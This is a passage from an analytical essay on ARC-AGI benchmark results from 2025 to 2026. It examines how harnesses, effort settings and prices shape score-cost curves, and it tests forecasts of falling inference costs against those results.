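In both columns, cost falls as effort rises. On a grid puzzle, a model thinks and then answers, so longer thinking costs more. In a game it pays for every move:

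$$\text{total cost} = \text{number of moves}\times\text{average cost per move}.$$

Higher effort tends to raise the cost of each move, but it also helps the model find the solution in fewer moves. In the standard harness the second effect was larger, and maximum effort cost 54% as much as medium effort. If each move cost at least as much at maximum effort as at medium, the model made at most 54% as many moves.

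Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Exhaustive search inside the games would have raised the action count. Astra described each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This weakens the critique, because each move gives the agent information about an unfamiliar game, so a system that thinks longer and moves less reaches the same skill with less experience. That is close to Chollet's 2019 definition of efficiency, which did not take the amount of thinking into account.

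The hidden games were new, but Astra's developer could have trained it on the public games or on imitations of them. Its results therefore do not prove that it had no prior practice with similar games.

### Whose curve it is

With Astra on high effort, changing the harness added 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. No effort setting in the standard harness did as much. The score-cost curve climbs steeply in the standard harness but is nearly flat with the adapter, because scores there are already close to the maximum. A score-cost curve on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on the model, the harness and the prices.

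The same gap appears in the latest results. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

The Foundation uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and its simplicity exposes weaknesses that a customised harness would hide. OpenAI replies that its models train and run with their reasoning retained, so the official test measures them under conditions that customers rarely encounter. OpenAI's position seems better for judging what a system can do, because people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and it would be odd to compare them with a machine that cannot. The standard harness still shows how well a model performs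 under an unfamiliar restriction on its memory, and Fable 5.2's results show that a model can do well under it. The harness also doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6's score of 7.8%, since the model reached only 38.3% on the public games even with OpenAI's version.

### Twenty cents a puzzle

Commercial results don't show whether high scores need a large company's computers. The Foundation's annual contest is a better test because every entry runs offline under a fixed compute limit. For ARC-AGI-2, Nguyen and Trinh give that limit as 12 hours on four L4 GPUs for 240 tasks. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% under the same limit, and the Foundation put its cost at $0.20 a task.

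On 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the best score, 91.25%. The 2025 price works out to $48 for a full run, or about $1 per processor-hour. At that rate, even a 2026 entry that used all 12 hours would cost about 20 cents a task. Poetiq's verified 54% a year earlier cost about 150 times as much per task.

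*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one leading entry reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, independently write and test programs for a puzzle. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The system fits the model on the contest machine by removing some of the model's parts and storing many of the remaining weights in three bits each. Another small model speeds up text generation. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

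Two other results show how much this kind of work matters. Nguyen and Trinh used the same open model under the same limits and reached 56.67%. They also raised the score of a smaller related model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they allocated the model's time. The Foundation had measured that smaller model at 42.4% for $0.45 a task, with no 12-hour limit.

In December 2025, the Foundation wrote that the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-1 and -2 was mainly a matter of engineering, while the efficiency gap "remains bottlenecked by science and ideas". That forecast looks wrong for ARC-AGI-2, where teams closed both gaps a year later, largely with engineering and better open models. They wrote, checked and revised programs, which was the refinement loop of 2025 at a much lower price. The research that made the open models cheap to run, such as designs that use only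 6 billion of 125 billion parameters for each token, could count in the forecast's favor. But none of these methods separates knowledge from reasoning, which was the Foundation's own example of a problem that needed a new idea.

The interactive contest shows a similar pattern at an earlier stage. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. When Tufa led at the end of June, ARC Prize (2026) reported that Tufa's agent played by writing and running Python. The team credited its gains to better base models and letting the model see images, and found that hand-made tools hurt performance.

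### What still favours the critique

The 20-cent figure excludes training, which Chollet's formula counts as experience. Frieder's final submissions included versions trained by reinforcement learning, and all the teams could use the public tasks. The 8,466 teams in the two 2026 contests also got plenty of feedback from their 98,208 submissions. Chollet and colleagues had warned that about 10,000 disclosed scores on the old ARC-AGI-1 tasks could leak information about them. In 2026 a separate private set decided the ARC-AGI-2 ranking, so a leak is less likely to explain the winning scores, but this doesn't remove the advantage of spending a year on one format.

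A low cost per task doesn't establish generality either. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that searches for short rules using built-in pattern detectors and no neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner, but it does so by searching through material that its designers supplied. The critics' worry about familiar material therefore applies even when spending is low.

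Outside ARC, systems that use more compute are not reliably better. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of robotic manipulation puzzles, the number of tokens an agent used did not track its success. In the version that gave agents extra information, Kimi 3.1 Pro used about 113 million tokens in a median trial and solved 31% of the puzzles, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the fewest tokens, 21 million. Weak models evidently can't match strong ones just by using more tokens, which suggests that test-time compute alone won't produce generality.

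Success in mathematics is harder for the critics to explain. Faisal reports that the Foundation itself cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. A search limited to familiar answers does not settle famous open problems. But mathematics does meet the Foundation's two 2025 conditions for reliable automation: the model has broad knowledge of the field, and its results can be checked.

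The critique's best remaining evidence is that models scored poorly at each launch. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, though the harness accounts for part of the ARC-AGI-3 result. People handled both formats without a new generation of training. Models caught up within about a year on ARC-AGI-2's grids and six months on ARC-AGI-3's games, so the weakness was temporary, but it recurred. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores from models that companies finished before its release, with and without their own adapters, will reveal more about generality than another point on ARC-AGI-2.

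## How the curves moved and what forecasts can take from them, 2025 to 2026

Models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so a new high score on either is weak evidence of generality. The tests are still useful for forecasting costs, because ARC Prize keeps running new models on them and recording the cost per puzzle. Forecasters need to separate the slope of one model's curve from the shift between one model's curve and the next. The slope is how much extra score more spending buys today, and the shift is how much cheaper the same score becomes over time.

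The two combine simply if new curves keep the shape of old ones. Let $s$ be the slope in points per tenfold rise in cost, and suppose the cost of any given score falls by a factor of $k$ each year. Someone whose budget stays the same then gains

$$s\,\log_{10}k\ \text{points a year}.$$

If costs are divided by the same factor every year, the savings offset the exponential cost of moving along the curve, and the score at a fixed budget climbs steadily until it nears the ceiling. With o1's slope of about 30 points per tenfold increase in cost, a fourfold yearly fall in cost adds 18 points a year, and a tenfold fall adds 30. Ord thought little of leftward shifts because they only divide costs by a constant, but the effect compounds when the shift repeats every year.

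### A glimpse of 2030

Ord's January 2025 forecast was about the shift. In the essay that Forethought published, he used two estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and compute itself was getting 1.4 times cheaper. Together these make costs fall about fourfold a year. The larger o3-preview run then seemed to cost about $3,000 a task, and an untrained person would do the task for $3, so closing the gap would take

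$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 4}\approx 5\ \text{years}.$$

Ord concluded that o3-preview showed what ordinary spending would buy in 2030. His best guess was that AI would exceed 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. He warned that the threefold figure was uncertain and came from the history of training, which might be a poor guide to costs at answer time.

Costs fell far faster than that. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview matched o3-preview's 87.5%, and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives a presumed cost of $44.26 a task. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 91.5% at $0.91 for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 89.0% at $0.02 for a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column below divides the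 Foundation's current cost estimate for o3-preview by four every year.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task | Cost at Ord's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, larger run | 87.5% | $4,560 | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | $44 (presumed) | $1,300 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $1,200 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 91.5% | $0.91 | $600 |
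| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | $500 |

GPT-5.2 Pro still cost two to four times as much as a person, assuming a person costs $3 to $5 a task. The first verified system to meet Ord's condition was probably Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic reports that the Foundation measured it at 94.0% on ARC-AGI-1 with a limit of 120,000 thinking tokens. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, cost $2.20 a task on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a limit of 64,000. Anthropic charged the same price per token for both models, so Opus 4.6 should have cost at most about $4 a task on ARC-AGI-2 and less on ARC-AGI-1. Even if that estimate is wrong, Opus 4.8 had certainly met the condition by 1 June.

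Ord's upper bound held, but the gap he expected to close in about five years closed in 12 to 16 months. He was right that o3-preview did not represent three months of ordinary progress, since the o3 that OpenAI sold in 2025 scored only 60.8% for 50 cents. But the o3-preview result did anticipate 2026, and his doubt about applying training trends to answer-time costs proved important.

### How fast is fast?

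From $4,560 to $0.02 is a fall of about 228,000-fold in 19 months. ARC Prize rounds to the cent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 180,000 to 300,000. Nobody should extrapolate it. Starting from the smaller o3-preview run, which scored 75.7% at $26, the fall is about 1,300-fold, and other starting points give other answers:

| Score to beat | Starting point | Later system | Fall in cost | Rate per year |
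|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | o3-preview, larger run, $4,560, December 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 89.0%, $0.02 | 228,000-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 75.7% | o3-preview, smaller run, $26, December 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 89.0%, $0.02 | 1,300-fold | 90-fold |
| 60.8% | o3, high effort, $0.50, June 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 89.0%, $0.02 | 25-fold | 17-fold |
| 35% | o1, high effort, $1.31, January 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, 48.5%, $0.031, November 2025 | 42-fold | 90-fold |

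The difference between the top two rows comes entirely from o3-preview. Its larger run cost 175 times as much as its smaller one for 11.8 more points, and 175 times 1,300 is about 228,000. The slope is shallow near the top of a curve, so a model that scores a few points higher at the same price can appear hundreds of times cheaper.

Reading the plot vertically avoids this problem. At about 50 cents a task, scores rose about 55 points in ten months, from o1's 20.5% in January 2025 to Gemini 3 Pro's 75% in November. o3 and then GPT-5 came in between, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* lists GPT-5 at 65.7%. With o1's slope of 30 points, the formula above converts the 55-point gain into a roughly 65-fold fall in cost, close to the rate in the table's last row. The agreement is encouraging because this comparison doesn't include o3-preview.

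List prices also inflate the decline. The $26 figure for the smaller o3-preview run assumes a price of $80 per million tokens. Even if the DeepSeek model needed only a tenth as many tokens, it would have to sell at about 60 cents per million to cost two cents, which is more than 130 times cheaper per token. Most of the 1,300-fold fall therefore probably comes from cheaper tokens. Tokens are cheaper partly because models are smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 284 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active at a time. The price gap also reflects the comparison of an unreleased OpenAI system, at an assumed price, with a cheap model from another seller.

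The measured fall in cost depends heavily on which seller's model ends the comparison. Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 88.0% for $0.67 in June 2026, and two months later the DeepSeek model scored one point higher for a thirty-fourth of the price, though the industry had not become 34 times more efficient in that time. If the comparison ends with Opus 4.8 instead, the 60.8% row shows a much higher score but no fall in cost.

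Prices can also rise. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at roughly double GPT-5.4's rate per token. If token use stayed the same, that alone would move every point on a model's curve right by about 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic cost axis. The DeepSeek update is easier to interpret. Artificial Analysis found that it kept its predecessor's architecture and price but scored considerably higher on a broad index of abilities, so the improvement must have come mainly from training.

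Some of the training probably involved ARC-like puzzles, though this affects the starting points too, since OpenAI had trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks. The bias comes from any increase in such training since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier report that the company had trained the model only on ARC-AGI-1's public training set. Anthropic had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. It also trained Opus 4.6 on public ARC-AGI-1 data but did not train it specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6 nevertheless reached 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37.6% for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. Practice with the shared format may have helped, but familiarity with ARC-AGI-2's own public tasks can't explain that jump.

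The measured drop in cost on ARC-AGI-2 depends just as much on which earlier system is the starting point. The DeepSeek model scored 61.4% for $0.04. Poetiq's refinement system had cost more than 700 times as much eight months earlier, but Opus 4.5 had cost only 55 times as much.

### The bend in GPT-5.5's curve

GPT-5.5 has one of the clearest curves for measuring slope, because its effort settings produced very different scores on ARC-AGI-2:

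| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Points per tenfold rise since the previous setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.0% | $0.35 | |
| Medium | 70.4% | $0.86 | 96 |
| High | 83.3% | $1.45 | 57 |
| Extra high | 85.0% | $1.87 | 15 |

Extending the line through the two cheapest settings predicts a score of 103% at $1.87. Working back from the slope at the top to the low setting implies that going from 33% to 85% multiplies the cost by about 2,400, but the actual multiple was 5.3. The scores trace the upper half of an S-curve, and the lower half must bend too, because that steep first line would reach zero at 16 cents.

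GPT-5.5's curve flattens more than the 100% limit alone would explain. On a standard S-curve that levels off at 100%, every tenfold rise in cost multiplies the odds of solving a task by the same factor. For GPT-5.5, that factor drops from about 56 on the first step to 26 and then to 3. The model may have its own ceiling below 100%, although the last gain of 1.7 points is only about two puzzles in a set of 120 and could easily be chance.

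Claude Opus 4.8's curves also flatten as cost rises. Its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 62.2% at $1.68 to 71.7% at $2.39, but only to 72.1% at $2.74. On ARC-AGI-1, its score rose from 92.0% at $1.04 to 92.5% at $2.33, a gain of 1.4 points per tenfold increase in cost, even less than o3-preview's 5 points.

Effort settings don't always change spending predictably. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 used all its available thinking tokens on ARC-AGI at every effort level, except when it stopped early on easier problems at low effort, so the scores were very similar. Such closely spaced points on a curve provide little evidence of how a large increase in thinking would affect scores.

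ARC-AGI-1 can no longer measure slopes among the best models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 97.5% at both high and maximum effort. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries between June and November 2026 share the top score of 98.5%, so further progress on this test can appear only as lower cost.

### A lasting burden or a launch price

In November 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that raising a model's benchmark score from 20% to 80% typically takes a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, took about a 10,000-fold increase in the compute used for that training. He read both figures off charts that OpenAI had published for o1 on a mathematics competition, and checked them against a few later models.

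Companies had been able to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply because they started with almost none. Ord thought this was ending, since once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Further gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which adds a cost every time the model runs. Unlike the cost of training, this can't be spread over more users. In one early example, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was probably built from.

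Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities are often expensive to use at first, but disputes that they stay expensive. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure weak, because it depends on few data points and training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3.

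Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. A model's bill can grow because the model costs more relative to a person doing the same task, or because it takes on tasks that would also take a person longer. Only the first threatens to make AI uneconomic. If a model does a job that would take a person twice as long, for twice the money, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the second kind, but the post's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

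ARC data can be used to test parts of all three positions. Ord's 100-fold rule implies an average slope of 30 points per tenfold rise, which matches o1 on ARC-AGI-1. Ord found roughly that slope for several OpenAI models on the same test in 2025. GPT-5.5 did not follow the rule on ARC-AGI-2, where its score rose from 33% to 83% for about four times the cost. This may be because ARC-AGI-2's puzzles vary less than ARC-AGI-1's in how much thought they need, so many become solvable at once. The rule is too rough to carry from one test to another. The plots can't be used to check the 10,000-fold estimate because they have no axis for training compute.

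ARC-AGI-1 strongly supports Epoch AI's view on whether costs persist. Its puzzles have stayed the same size, so it is easy to track how a model's cost compares with a person's. If a person costs $5, the larger o3-preview run cost about 900 times as much as a person, Opus 4.8 at medium effort less than a fifth as much, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 about 1/250 as much. The gain from o3-preview's extra samples was inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense, but progress since then has come with lower costs. Because the puzzles are all small, the test can't show whether costs also stay proportionate on longer work.

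ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that question, and Ord's worry still applies there. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest near-perfect run in ARC Prize's September 2026 results cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. The Foundation paid human testers $115 for a session of about nine games plus $5 for each game they completed, or at most about $18 a game. By that measure, Astra cost about 18 times as much as a person, even though it needed fewer moves. The first strong results on ARC-AGI-1, in 2024, also cost much more than paying people to do the same tasks.

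Epoch AI had also warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models, especially those trained to imitate stronger ones. The Foundation's results give this some support. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. Part of that gap may come from the harness, since a better one raised Astra's score by up to 60 points. Still, a forecaster who treated the two models as equal because they tied on ARC-AGI-1 would have been badly wrong about ARC-AGI-3.

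### What to extrapolate

The most useful quantity to project is the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, starting from an ordinary commercial model and choosing a score well below the ceiling. On ARC-AGI-1, that cost has fallen between 17-fold and 90-fold a year. The upper rate can't last long, because a model still has to read the demonstrations and write out a grid, which sets a minimum cost. For work that is less like ARC and that companies have practised less, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 times a year seems a safer guess, though it also comes from benchmarks.

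A slope is safe to use only between measured settings. A buyer can use it to decide whether to pay for the next effort level of a model already on sale, but it gives almost no information about next year's model. Progress on new abilities could also slow even while the price of old ones falls fast. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that he expected added compute's contribution to progress to roughly halve, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and -2 are too close to the maximum to show such a slowdown if it comes.

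ARC-AGI-3 is a new test of the cost forecasts. Astra's price per game needs to fall about 18-fold to match what the Foundation paid people. Starting from September 2026, that would happen between spring and autumn 2027 at the rates seen on ARC-AGI-1, between December 2027 and the middle of 2028 at Epoch AI's rates, and in late 2028 at Ord's original fourfold pace. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 96.37% before the end of September, so part of the gap may already have closed.
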